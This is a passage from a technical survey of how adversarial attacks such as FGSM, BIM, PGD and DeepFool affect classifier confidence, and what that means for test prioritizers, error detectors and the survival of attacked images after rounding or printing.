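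The MNIST figure for full-budget BIM is much higher, at 60.7%, possibly because the MNIST seeds began with almost no uncertainty and had little room to go lower. The measure counts an increase of any size, so it doesn't show how uncertain the model became. Dropout variation is also different from softmax confidence, though the two are related, because switching off some units rarely changes the probabilities much when the wrong logit leads by a wide margin.

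### Recent measurements of softmax confidence

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) compare the attacks more directly in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They ran BIM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on two CIFAR-100 classifiers, the convolutional network VGG16 and the vision transformer ViTB16. They kept only the seeds that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

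They report their results as an *AUC*, the area under a curve that describes how well a score separates two groups. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ordinary image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one. A value near 1 means that the attacked images nearly always have lower confidence, and 0.5 means that confidence can't separate the groups at all.

| Attack | VGG16, AUC of confidence | ViTB16, AUC of confidence |
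|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| PGD | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model was about as confident in its errors on BIM inputs as in its predictions on ordinary images, and it was almost always less confident in its errors on DeepFool inputs. A second score in the same study uses the *Gini impurity*, which, like entropy, depends on every class's probability. On VGG16 this score was 0.52 for BIM and 0.96 for DeepFool, so the two methods differ in the whole set of probabilities as well as in the highest one.

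Capelli and colleagues attribute the near ties after DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner to "hyper-parameter choice", meaning the settings they gave those attacks, so these results are weaker evidence that each attack has a typical confidence than they first appear. Their figures are a good guide to what BIM and DeepFool do with ordinary settings on these two networks, but not to what either attack would do with other settings.

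In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) varied the budget of a single attack. They ran PGD, which differs from BIM mainly in its random start, on 14 CIFAR-10 models with three runs each. The AUC of confidence was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, an attacked image therefore had higher confidence than an ordinary one in nearly 98% of random pairs.

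Part of the drop between 2/255 and 4/255 could come from attacks that failed at the smaller budget, since a failed attack usually leaves a correct answer with reduced confidence. Failed attacks can't explain much of the drop beyond 4/255, because in a further test on four of the models, PGD changed 98% of the predictions at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. The errors became more confident because the larger budget let the attack continue further past the boundary.

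Even BIM and PGD don't have one typical AUC. PGD's AUC was 0.50 on Capelli's VGG16 and 0.023 at Kalita and Singh's largest budget. The studies used different datasets and networks, so the budget can't account for the whole difference, but either result alone would be misleading.

### When a run doesn't fit the pattern

Podder and Ghosh report the average loss after each attack, which also shows how far the probability of the true class has fallen. A loss of $J$ means the model gives the true class a probability of $e^{-J}$. Their comparison appears to use MNIST, because its FGSM figures nearly match the ones they list for that dataset.

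| Attack | Mean loss | PSNR (decibels) | Root-mean-square change implied by PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.08 | 22.5 | 0.075 |
| BIM | 16.5 | 22.55 | 0.075 |
| PGD | 80.89 | 13.52 | 0.21 |
| DeepFool | 2,782.88 | 2.617 | 0.74 |

FGSM and BIM changed the images by the same amount, but BIM's mean loss was more than five times as high. FGSM's loss of 3.08 corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the true class, and BIM's loss of 16.5 to less than one in ten million. PGD's loss was higher still, but its changes were nearly three times as large as BIM's, so the gap between their losses reflects their settings more than PGD's random start.

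The DeepFool result is inconsistent with images near the decision boundary. If the true class is tied for first among ten classes, its probability is at least 0.1, so its loss is at most $\ln 10$, or 2.30. An overshoot of 2% would barely change that. The reported loss is more than a thousand times higher, and the PSNR implies that a typical pixel changed by about three quarters of its range.

Something in the set-up must have pushed DeepFool's inputs far past the boundary. The cause is unclear and may have affected other attacks too, since in the same comparison the model still classified 97.7% of images correctly after the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is normally one of the strongest. The figures are therefore poor evidence about DeepFool in general, but they show that the errors in a test set labelled "DeepFool" can't be assumed to have low confidence without checking.

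### Choosing the confidence directly

A tester who needs errors at a particular confidence can use that confidence as the attack's stopping rule. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) applies this rule to two-class detectors of manipulated images. An attack counts as successful only when the wrong logit exceeds the right one by more than a chosen amount $c$. According to the paper, FGSM and PGD can both use this condition.

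With two classes, a gap of $c$ guarantees a confidence above $\sigma(c)$. Setting $c$ to 2.2 gives at least 0.90, and 4.6 gives at least 0.99. With more classes, the confidence also depends on $r$, so stopping at a target softmax probability is simpler.

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, ran BIM in this way on 80 ImageNet images against an Inception v3 network. They used a version that moves towards a chosen class and continued until the network gave that class a probability of 0.99. The step size was 0.004, about one brightness level, with at most 1,000 iterations and a budget as large as the whole pixel range. In one example, the network classified the altered picture of an umbrella as a "slug" with more than 99% confidence.

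High confidence may require a change that people can see. Göpfert and colleagues show visible patterns in BIM's images, especially in smooth areas, and list the target certainty as one factor that determines whether they appear. A tester who raises the target certainty should check that the original label still fits the image, particularly with a perturbation budget as large as theirs.

The same choice exists for other attacks. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) uses the Carlini-Wagner attack to produce both low-confidence and high-confidence misclassified inputs. The wrong class is just ahead of every other class in the low-confidence inputs, and its probability exceeds 90% in the high-confidence ones. Carlini-Wagner can therefore produce more than the near ties found in Capelli's study.

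An attack that uses numerical minimisation can still end well away from a tie. *MiniFool* (2025) describes such an attack and gives an MNIST example in which a network classified an altered 9 as a 4 with 93% confidence and gave "9" only 6%. That corresponds to a logit gap of about 2.7, compared with 0.08 for DeepFool on a linear seed with a margin of 4.

### What stays specific to each method

If settings can move the confidence this much, the attack's name might seem useless. It still tells a tester what will happen by default.

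When FGSM uses one budget for a whole test set, the confidences of its misclassified inputs vary widely, because each seed is a different distance from the decision boundary. In the first table of this section, these confidences ranged from 0.84 to 0.9995 for FGSM and from 0.51 to 0.55 for DeepFool. To get a similarly narrow range from FGSM, the tester would have to search for a separate budget for every image.

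DeepFool's range is probably wider on real networks than on a linear model. In the SuperDeepFool experiments, DeepFool's changes could shrink by about 10% before the share of errors fell sharply, which suggests a typical $k$ of about 1/0.9, or 1.11. If the margin fell evenly along the change, a seed with a margin of 4 would give an error with confidence 0.61, and one with a margin of 10 would give 0.75. These are rough estimates, since real margins don't fall evenly, but they suggest that errors "just past the boundary" can have quite different confidences.

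The methods also differ in how confident a misclassification they can produce. On the toy classifier, FGSM can't produce a margin below −2, so the classifier's confidence in the wrong class can't exceed 0.88 at any budget, and FGSM would fail a requirement of 0.90. BIM passes 0.90 at its third step, with a confidence of 0.93 and a perturbation of L2 size 0.79. DeepFool reaches 0.90 with an overshoot of about 0.61 and a perturbation of L2 size 0.77.

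With FGSM, confidence may even fall as the budget grows, as it does on the toy classifier beyond a budget of 1. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports that the mean prediction confidence of a large collection of CIFAR-10 networks eventually dropped again as FGSM's budget increased. Raising FGSM's budget is therefore an unreliable way to get more confident errors. Giving BIM more steps or a larger budget usually works better.

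### Calibration and architecture

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on about 80% of the inputs it classifies with a confidence of 0.8. A common correction for poor calibration is *temperature scaling*, which divides the logits by a number $T$ before softmax. The predicted class stays the same, but a $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence.

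On a linear model with two classes, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produce the same images at any temperature, because dividing the logits changes neither the signs of the gradient nor the distance to the boundary. Only the reported confidence changes:

$$\text{FGSM and full-budget BIM: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\|w\|_1 - m}{T}\right), \qquad \text{DeepFool: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{\eta m}{T}\right).$$

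For the seed with a margin of 4, a temperature of 2 lowers the model's confidence on the FGSM input from 0.996 to 0.94 and on the DeepFool input from 0.52 to 0.51. At a temperature of 10, the values are 0.64 and 0.50. A fixed threshold such as 0.9 could therefore catch the misclassified FGSM input on one version of a model and miss it on another, even though both versions make the same predictions.

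Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, although Kalita and Singh state that it doesn't. Their claim is exact for two classes. Logits of (2, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.79, and logits of (1, 0, −20) give 0.73. With a temperature of 2, the first falls to 0.58 and the second only to 0.62, which reverses their order. The effect matters most when inputs differ in how much probability lies outside the top two classes, as DeepFool's misclassified inputs can.

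Training also affects confidence. Kalita and Singh trained two final layers on the same ResNet-20 features for CIFAR-10. The fully trained layer had 92.1% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.963, while the one trained for 50 steps had 79.3% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.255. They didn't compare attacks on the two layers. Based on the linear formula, errors from every attack would probably have low confidence on the briefly trained layer because its logits are close together.

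Calibration on ordinary images is also a poor guide to calibration on attacked ones. When a calibrated model gives ordinary images a confidence of 0.99, it classifies about 99% of them correctly, but if a tester keeps only FGSM's or BIM's errors, the model's accuracy on that set is zero. DeepFool's errors instead fall at low confidence, where ordinary images are scarce. Capelli and colleagues found that ViTB16's accuracy varied irregularly at low confidence, even though earlier work had led them to expect good calibration.

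Architecture can make a large difference to confidence under a single attack. In Goodfellow's MNIST experiments, FGSM at the same budget produced much more confident errors on the maxout network than on the softmax classifier. The difference between the two networks in Capelli's study was much smaller. Changing from VGG16 to ViTB16 moved BIM's AUC from 0.51 to 0.56 and DeepFool's from 0.96 to 0.93. By comparison, changing only PGD's budget moved Kalita and Singh's average from 0.370 to 0.023. Two networks are too few to establish that architecture generally matters less than the budget, so a tester should record the confidence of each error on the model under test.

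## What the confidence patterns do to test prioritizers and error detectors

With the usual settings, testing tools that rely on the model's probabilities find DeepFool's errors early but may rank full-budget BIM's errors behind correct answers. A tool's score on attacked images therefore depends heavily on which attacks produced them.

### Four scores computed from the probabilities

Test prioritizers order inputs by a score. Four common scores need only the softmax probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

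| Score | Formula | Inputs to label first |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | $\max_i p_i$ | lowest values |
| Probability gap | $p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}}$ | lowest values |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ | highest values |
| DeepGini | $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ | highest values |

Feng and colleagues explain DeepGini as the chance that two independent random draws from the model's class probabilities give different classes. The chance that the draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities, so DeepGini is one minus that sum. It is 0.5 for an output of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1).

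The toy classifier's inputs from the previous section get these scores:

| Input | Model's answer | Probability gap | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | wrong | 0.04 | 0.499 |
| Early-stopped BIM | wrong | 0.24 | 0.470 |
| FGSM, budget 1 | wrong | 0.76 | 0.210 |
| Seed | correct | 0.96 | 0.035 |
| Full-budget BIM | wrong | 0.98 | 0.019 |

DeepGini ranks the full-budget BIM input last, behind the correctly classified seed. If the set contained thousands of correctly classified inputs like the seed, the tester would label all of them before reaching this error.

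The four scores always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, because each then depends only on the confidence, but their rankings can differ when there are more. For example, DeepFool tends to leave two classes nearly tied, as in an output of (0.48, 0.47, 0.05). This output has a lower highest probability and a smaller gap between the top two classes than (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so it ranks first by those two scores. But it ranks second by DeepGini and entropy, because its DeepGini is 0.55 against 0.62 and its entropy is also lower.

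Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DeepGini will miss an error if the model gives the wrong class a high probability. They argue that it still finds a large share of errors in practice, but whether it does depends on where the errors come from.

### How to read an APFD score

Researchers usually compare prioritizers by the *average percentage of fault detection* (APFD), which measures how early an ordering reaches the errors. If a set has $N$ inputs, $M$ of them errors, and the errors are at positions $t_1, \dots, t_M$ in the ordering, then

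$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{t_1 + \dots + t_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}.$$

A perfect ordering has the errors at positions 1 to $M$, which add up to $M(M+1)/2$. Substituting this gives a ceiling of

$$1 - \frac{M}{2N}.$$

The worst ordering puts every error at the end and scores $M/(2N)$. In a random ordering, the average position of an error is $(N+1)/2$, so the expected score is 0.5 whatever the number of errors.

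The highest possible score falls as the share of errors rises. For the ResNet20 that misclassifies 753 of 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, a perfect ordering scores 0.962. If half the inputs are errors, a perfect ordering scores 0.75. A prioritizer that scores 0.74 is therefore mediocre on the first set but almost perfect on the second.

APFD can be converted into the AUC from the previous section, which doesn't depend on the share of errors. For a prioritizer, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen error comes before a randomly chosen correct answer. Let $W$ be the number of pairs in which the correct answer comes first. Each such pair pushes an error back by one position, so the positions add up to $M(M+1)/2 + W$. The AUC is $1 - W/(M(N-M))$, and combining the two gives

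$$\text{APFD} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(1 - \tfrac{M}{N}\right)\left(\text{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

In the toy table, four of the five inputs are errors, and DeepGini ranks only one of them, the full-budget BIM input, after the seed. The AUC is therefore 3/4. The APFD is 0.55, close to its maximum of 0.6 for this table, but a reader who saw only the APFD might think that DeepGini had barely beaten a random ordering.

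Some papers avoid the problem by rescaling APFD. Feng and colleagues set the worst possible ordering to 0 and the best to 1, which makes the rescaled score equal to the AUC. They report 0.991 for DeepGini with a LeNet-5 network on the MNIST test set plus 39,705 attacked images. About 80% of these inputs were misclassified, so the highest possible APFD before rescaling was about 0.60, and DeepGini's unscaled score must have been just below that.

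### Prioritizers on a mixture of five attacks

Li and colleagues compared 22 existing prioritizers with their own, called DuFP. For each image dataset, they used the original test set and an adversarial set, which was the half-attacked mixture described earlier, made with FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The table gives APFD on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the highest APFD possible on the adversarial set if the model had misclassified every attacked image.

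| Dataset | DeepGini, original set | DeepGini, adversarial set | DuFP, adversarial set | Ceiling if every attacked image is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.837 | 0.516 | 0.668 | 0.731 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.772 | 0.496 | 0.556 | 0.701 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.887 | 0.503 | 0.658 | 0.738 |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 0.869 | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, DeepGini and the other three scores computed from probabilities did about as well on the adversarial set as a random ordering. On SVHN all four scored between 0.502 and 0.504, so switching from DeepGini to entropy or the probability gap wouldn't have helped.

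The lower ceiling accounts for part of the drop. On the original Fashion-MNIST set, DeepGini's APFD corresponds to an AUC of 0.864. At the same AUC, its APFD would have been 0.668 on a set with 53.8% errors. So about 0.17 of the 0.32 drop could come from the larger share of errors, and the remaining 0.15 comes from worse ordering. If some attacks failed, the share of errors was smaller and worse ordering explains more of the drop.

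Scores hardly fall on ImageNet-100, but not every attacked image there was an error. If every one had been, DeepGini and DuFP could not both have scored above the ceiling in the last column. DuFP's score of 0.851 means that at most 29.9% of the whole set were errors. The model misclassifies 11.2% of the original images, so at most about 49% of the attacked half can have been errors. The true share was probably much lower, since even DuFP doesn't order inputs perfectly. If its AUC was the same as on the original images, only about 17% of the whole set and 22% of the attacked half were errors.

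The model still classified most of the attacked ImageNet-100 images correctly, so most of the errors the tools could find were ones it makes without an attack. The results therefore don't show that DeepGini handles attacks well on larger photographs. Li and colleagues don't report the attack budgets, so it is unclear why so many of the attacks failed.

### What helps when the probabilities don't

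For each class, DuFP uses the nearest training examples to estimate how densely that class fills the region around the input's features in the network's second-to-last layer. It then computes two scores. The *ambiguity score* is high when the strongest competing class is nearly as dense there as the predicted class, or denser. The *atypicality score* is high when the predicted class has few training examples nearby, even if no competitor has more. DuFP rescales the two scores and adds them, usually with a weight of 0.8 on ambiguity and 0.2 on atypicality.

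This can help with confident errors, because an attack that raises the probability of "shirt" doesn't necessarily give the image the features of a typical shirt. DuFP's Fashion-MNIST score fell from 0.875 on the original set to 0.668 on the adversarial one, but this corresponds to a smaller drop in AUC, from 0.905 to 0.863, if every attacked image was an error. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was at most about 0.64, so using features doesn't guarantee good results. DuFP also took 12.8 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.03 seconds for DeepGini, although both times are trivial compared with the time labelling takes.

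*Neuron activation coverage*, an older method, did surprisingly well on the adversarial sets. It counts the units in a network whose output is above a threshold, and one version of the prioritizer puts the inputs that activate the most units first. That version scored 0.319 on the original Fashion-MNIST images, much worse than a random ordering, but 0.635 on the adversarial set, second only to DuFP. On adversarial SVHN it came first with 0.694. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks happen to activate units that are rarely active. A tester who chose a prioritizer by its results on these attacked images could get one that puts the model's ordinary Fashion-MNIST errors near the end.

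Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) had already given reason to be careful with coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, they pointed out that earlier studies had added attacked images to a test set and credited the attacks with the rise in coverage, without checking whether any extra images would do the same. In their own check on CIFAR-10, adding 5,000 images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack raised a related coverage measure from 58.5% to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.5%.

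### How a mixture hides the differences between attacks

A prioritizer with an APFD near 0.5 can still be useful. Suppose a test set has 50 correct answers, 25 DeepFool errors and 25 full-budget BIM errors. If DeepGini ranks all the DeepFool errors first, then the correct answers, then the BIM errors, the average position of an error is 50.5. The APFD is therefore 0.5, the same as a random ordering gives on average.

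A tester following DeepGini's ranking would find an error with each of the first 25 labels, compared with about one in two when labelling at random. The next 50 labels would reveal no errors. A tester who could label only 25 inputs would think DeepGini worked very well, but would not see any BIM errors.

Li and colleagues also use *test-relative coverage*, which takes the labelling budget into account. It divides the number of errors found by the largest number the tester could have found with that many labels. In the example, it is 100% after 25 labels and 50% after 50. It shows where in the ordering the errors are, but not which attack made them.

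The AUC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUCs for each kind of error, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. Five attacks with AUCs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05 average 0.5, as do five attacks that each have an AUC of 0.5. We can't tell these cases apart from the scores that Li and colleagues report for the whole mixture. The confidence differences in the previous section suggest that the truth is closer to the first case, with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner near the top and BIM and PGD near the bottom, but this is inferred from other models and settings.

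With a single attack, ordering by confidence can be clearly worse than random. Kalita and Singh mixed ordinary CIFAR-10 images with images attacked by PGD at a budget of 2/255. Ranking the errors in this mixture by confidence gave an AUC of 0.32, which would be an APFD of 0.41 if half the set were errors. PGD is close enough to BIM that full-budget BIM would probably cause the same problem, though they didn't test it.

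Another score is based on whether a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the input, such as a small rotation, blurring or JPEG compression. Its AUC on the same mixture was 0.87. But on ordinary errors it did slightly worse than confidence, with 0.904 against 0.920 on the same group of models. It also needs an extra run of the model for each change, so it is worth using mainly when a tester expects confident errors.

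The weighted average also helps explain why DeepGini did so well in the MNIST experiment by Feng and colleagues. They used FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels. The total of 39,705 attacked images suggests each attack supplied about a quarter. For the overall AUC to reach 0.991, the AUC for BIM's errors must have been at least about 0.96. The model must therefore have been less confident in nearly all of those errors than in its correct answers, as expected from early stopping or a small budget. DeepGini's success there is therefore consistent with its failure on the later adversarial sets, even though both experiments included BIM inputs.

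Chen and colleagues warn that FGSM alone isn't enough to evaluate a testing method and recommend adding attacks such as BIM and Carlini-Wagner. That is good advice as long as the results for each attack are kept separate.

### From ordering inputs to flagging them

A prioritizer only ranks inputs, but an error detector must accept or reject each one, so it needs a threshold. In the CIFAR-100 study from the previous section, Capelli and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of the ordinary images the model classified correctly. They then measured the share of errors it accepted. A perfect detector would accept none of them, and one that ignored the input would accept 95%.

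The attacks didn't all succeed equally often:

| Attack | Success rate on VGG16 | Success rate on ViTB16 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 84% | 68% |
| PGD | 95% | 89% |
| DeepFool | 82% | 53% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% |

DeepFool's 53% success rate on the transformer is strangely low for an attack without a perturbation budget, possibly because its iteration limit was low. The detectors were tested only on successful attacks, so the DeepFool and BIM results come from different seeds. Each attack may have failed mostly on the seeds hardest for it, so the difference in seeds could explain some of the difference between the attacks' results.

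With the threshold in place, a detector based on VGG16's confidence accepted 19% of DeepFool's errors and 82% of BIM's. It accepted 65% of the errors that VGG16 made on unaltered images, so neither attack predicted its performance on those well. On ViTB16, the detector accepted 30% of DeepFool's errors and 69% of BIM's.

An AUC can also hide part of the confidence pattern. BIM's AUC on VGG16 was close to 0.5, as if its errors and ordinary images had the same confidence, yet the detector rejected 18% of BIM's errors and only 5% of correct answers. These results would both make sense if BIM left some errors with unusually low confidence and many others with unusually high confidence, because the two groups would roughly cancel out in the AUC.

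### Detectors that look beyond the probabilities

Capelli and colleagues compared confidence with several detectors that use more information:

- *MACS*, their own method, estimates a class from the activity in each of many layers and checks whether the pattern across layers is typical of the predicted class.
- *Feature squeezing* smooths the image or stores its brightness with fewer levels, then checks how much the model's output changes.
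- The *deep Mahalanobis detector* (DMD) measures how unusual the activity in each layer is compared with the training images. It combines the measurements with a logistic regression, which someone has to fit on examples of good and bad inputs.

The table gives the AUC for separating ordinary images from successful attacks. The last two rows differ only in the examples used to fit DMD's regression.

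| Detector | BIM, VGG16 | DeepFool, VGG16 | BIM, ViTB16 | DeepFool, ViTB16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| MACS | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DMD, fitted on the tested attack | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| DMD, fitted on the other three attacks | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

On BIM, every detector in the table that uses more than the probabilities did much better than confidence. On DeepFool, confidence already worked so well that these detectors could add little, and on VGG16 it beat all of them. Whether looking inside the network seems worthwhile therefore depends on which of the two attacks is used for testing.

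Some of these gains look smaller at the threshold. MACS raised the AUC for BIM on VGG16 from 0.51 to 0.78, but it still accepted 77% of BIM's errors, compared with 82% for confidence. It did better on ViTB16, accepting 51% compared with 69% for confidence.

Feature squeezing had the same AUC for BIM and DeepFool on VGG16, but at the threshold it accepted 28% of BIM's errors and 67% of DeepFool's, whereas confidence accepted more of BIM's. Feature squeezing also added about 290 times the model's own running time on VGG16, compared with about 2.8 times for MACS.

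### Tuning a detector on one attack and testing it on another

The toy classifier shows how a detector tuned on one generator's errors can miss another's. Suppose the detector flags any input whose confidence is below a single cutoff, set halfway between the confidences of the correct seed (0.982) and DeepFool's error (0.519). With this cutoff of about 0.75, it also catches the early-stopped BIM input, but misses the FGSM input at 0.88 and the full-budget BIM input at 0.99.

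If the same person tunes the detector on full-budget BIM, the error has the *higher* confidence, so the detector flags anything above about 0.986. It catches the BIM error but accepts the inputs from DeepFool, early-stopped BIM and FGSM. Each detector is perfect on the attack used to tune it, but one accepts high-confidence inputs and the other flags them.

The same reversal would happen with real networks. A detector that learned to treat high confidence as a warning would raise the AUC that Kalita and Singh found for PGD at 8/255 from 0.023 to 0.977. On the same models' ordinary errors, the AUC would fall from 0.920 to 0.080, so the detector would usually rate wrong answers as less suspicious than right ones.

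A detector with more measurements has more ways to avoid this, but it can still learn features specific to the attack it was fitted on. On VGG16, DMD's AUC for BIM fell from 0.78 to 0.70 when Capelli and colleagues fitted it on the other attacks instead of BIM. For DeepFool it fell from 0.94 to 0.87. The losses on ViTB16 were 0.03 or less, which suggests a detector can sometimes transfer well.

This test may be too easy, however. When BIM was left out, the examples still included its close relative PGD, and when DeepFool was left out, they still included the similar Carlini-Wagner attack. A stricter test would leave out BIM and PGD together, then DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner together.

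DMD did far worse when the examples it was fitted on were less like the test examples. Capelli and colleagues also used it for a separate task, recognising images that don't belong to any CIFAR-100 class. When they fitted it on house numbers from SVHN and tested it on scene photographs from Places365, its AUC on ViTB16 was 0.03, compared with 0.99 when they fitted it on Places365. These images weren't attacked, but the result shows that a fitted detector can rank inputs in almost exactly the wrong order.

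Fitting the detector on the model's natural errors doesn't solve the problem either. Fitted this way and used with the usual threshold, DMD accepted 95% of BIM's errors on both networks, no better than a detector that ignored the input. It accepted 84% of DeepFool's errors on VGG16 and 93% on ViTB16.

Detectors can also be trained without examples of errors. The one described in *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) learns only from ordinary images. It learns which values are normal in each layer and which patterns in one layer normally follow from those in the layer before. It treats any input that breaks these regularities as an attack, so its developers don't have to decide in advance which attacks to expect.

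On two CIFAR-10 networks, the detector caught all of the FGSM and BIM images but only 91% and 93% of DeepFool's, and it wrongly flagged about 4% of ordinary images. Ma and colleagues attribute the misses to DeepFool being untargeted and making much smaller changes. The smaller changes are the more convincing explanation, because their FGSM and BIM attacks were also untargeted. The exact rates are uncertain because each attack was tested on only 100 images per network, but DeepFool's images were harder to detect than BIM's here, even though a detector based on confidence catches them far more easily.

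## Whether the inputs stay misclassified after saving, transformation or a change of model

When an attack finishes, the tester knows only that the current model misclassifies the input in its current form. Saving the input to a file, preprocessing it or retraining the model can each remove the error.

### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Attacks compute with fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.4, the file stores 120, so the change is lost.

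Suppose all 3,072 weights in the FGSM section's linear model have an absolute value of 0.1. Moving every input value by one brightness level in the attack's direction then lowers the margin by 307.2/255, or about 1.2. DeepFool with its usual overshoot moves each value by the same amount as the others, because the weights are equally large.

| Seed margin | DeepFool's change, in levels | Margin before saving | Change after rounding, in levels | Margin after saving |
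|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.69 | −0.04 | 2 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 3.39 | −0.08 | 3 | 0.39 |

In the first row, the saved file is identical to the seed. In the second, rounding happens to strengthen the attack, and in the third it removes enough of the change to restore the correct answer. Rounding doesn't alter the change made by FGSM with a budget of 8/255, because FGSM moves each value by exactly eight levels.

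Some software doesn't round to the nearest whole number. *DMS* (2024) also lists rounding up and truncating, which drops the digits after the decimal point. Truncation turns 120.42 into 120 but 119.58 into 119, so it erases small increases and enlarges small decreases. If half the changes in the first row are decreases, truncation leaves a margin of about −0.10, and the input stays misclassified. *DMS* uses the loss gradient to round each pixel in the way that helps the attack.

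### What happens to real attacks

Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to degrade their attack's images only slightly. They corrected any degradation with a search that changes one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed in their experiments.

The problem was larger for other attacks and without that repair. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) compares the success of 20 published attack and verification tools before and after converting the images to whole numbers. For 14 of the tools, some images were no longer misclassified after the conversion. The table gives the share of images that the model misclassified.

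| Attack | Data and network | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST, LeNet-1 | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| BIM, original code | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet, ResNet34 | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner, default | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 100% | 10% |
| Carlini-Wagner, logit gap of 15 | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 100% | 99% |

Bu and colleagues warn that the tools used different data and settings, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the attacks. The ImageNet rows also use only 100 images each, but a loss of 77 errors out of 100 is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

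All of BIM's inputs stayed misclassified after conversion to whole brightness levels because its original code changes pixels in whole-level steps. When Bu and colleagues switched to the version in Foolbox, an attack library, 90% of BIM's inputs were no longer misclassified after conversion. That version runs the attack and then searches for a smaller change that still causes misclassification, which leaves fractional values close to the decision boundary. A small share of FGSM's inputs stopped being misclassified because its budget of 0.3 equals 76.5 levels, and this loss disappeared when they used 76/255 instead.

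DeepFool is the most exposed of the three to rounding because it looks for a small change and stops just past the decision boundary. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) gives the same explanation for iterative attacks that finish near the boundary, and adds that rounding hardly matters when the change is large. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) shows how small these changes can be, reporting the mean L2 size for each attack under Foolbox's default settings. The table converts those sizes into root-mean-square changes per value, assuming pixels from 0 to 1 and the usual 224 × 224 input for ImageNet.

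| Dataset | FGSM, levels | BIM, levels | DeepFool, levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A typical DeepFool change on ImageNet is a tenth of a pixel level, so rounding to whole levels removes most of it. On MNIST, DeepFool's changes are about 16 levels, so rounding should have little effect.

Bu and colleagues increased DeepFool's overshoot to make its change about 1.5 times and then about twice as large, but only 23% and 24% of the images, respectively, remained misclassified after conversion. This is probably because doubling a change of a tenth of a level gives only a fifth of a level, which still rounds to zero.

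The safest routine is to save each input in a lossless format such as PNG, reload it through the model's normal preprocessing, check the prediction, and remove the input from the set of errors if the model now classifies it correctly. If a tester skipped this check on 1,000 DeepFool inputs and the model classified 77% of them correctly after reloading, the set would contain 770 correct predictions recorded as errors. A prioritizer would then score poorly for ranking those inputs late, even though they belong there.

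Saving the inputs as raw floating-point values avoids the loss caused by rounding to 8 bits. That is fine for a laboratory comparison, but these inputs would never reach a model that receives only 8-bit images in use.

### Printing and photographing the inputs

Kurakin and colleagues tested a much rougher change by printing attacked images on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone, cropping the pictures out automatically and running Inception v3 on them again. They took the photographs in normal indoor light without carefully controlling the angle or distance.

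They measured the result with the *destruction rate*:

$$\text{destruction rate} = \frac{\text{errors that the model classifies correctly after the transformation}}{\text{errors before the transformation}}.$$

Both counts include only images whose seeds the model had classified correctly. Each condition used 102 images. One series used randomly chosen images, and the other used images that the model classified correctly before the attack and misclassified afterwards with a confidence of at least 0.8.

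| Budget (out of 255) | FGSM, random images | FGSM, confident errors | BIM, random images | BIM, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |

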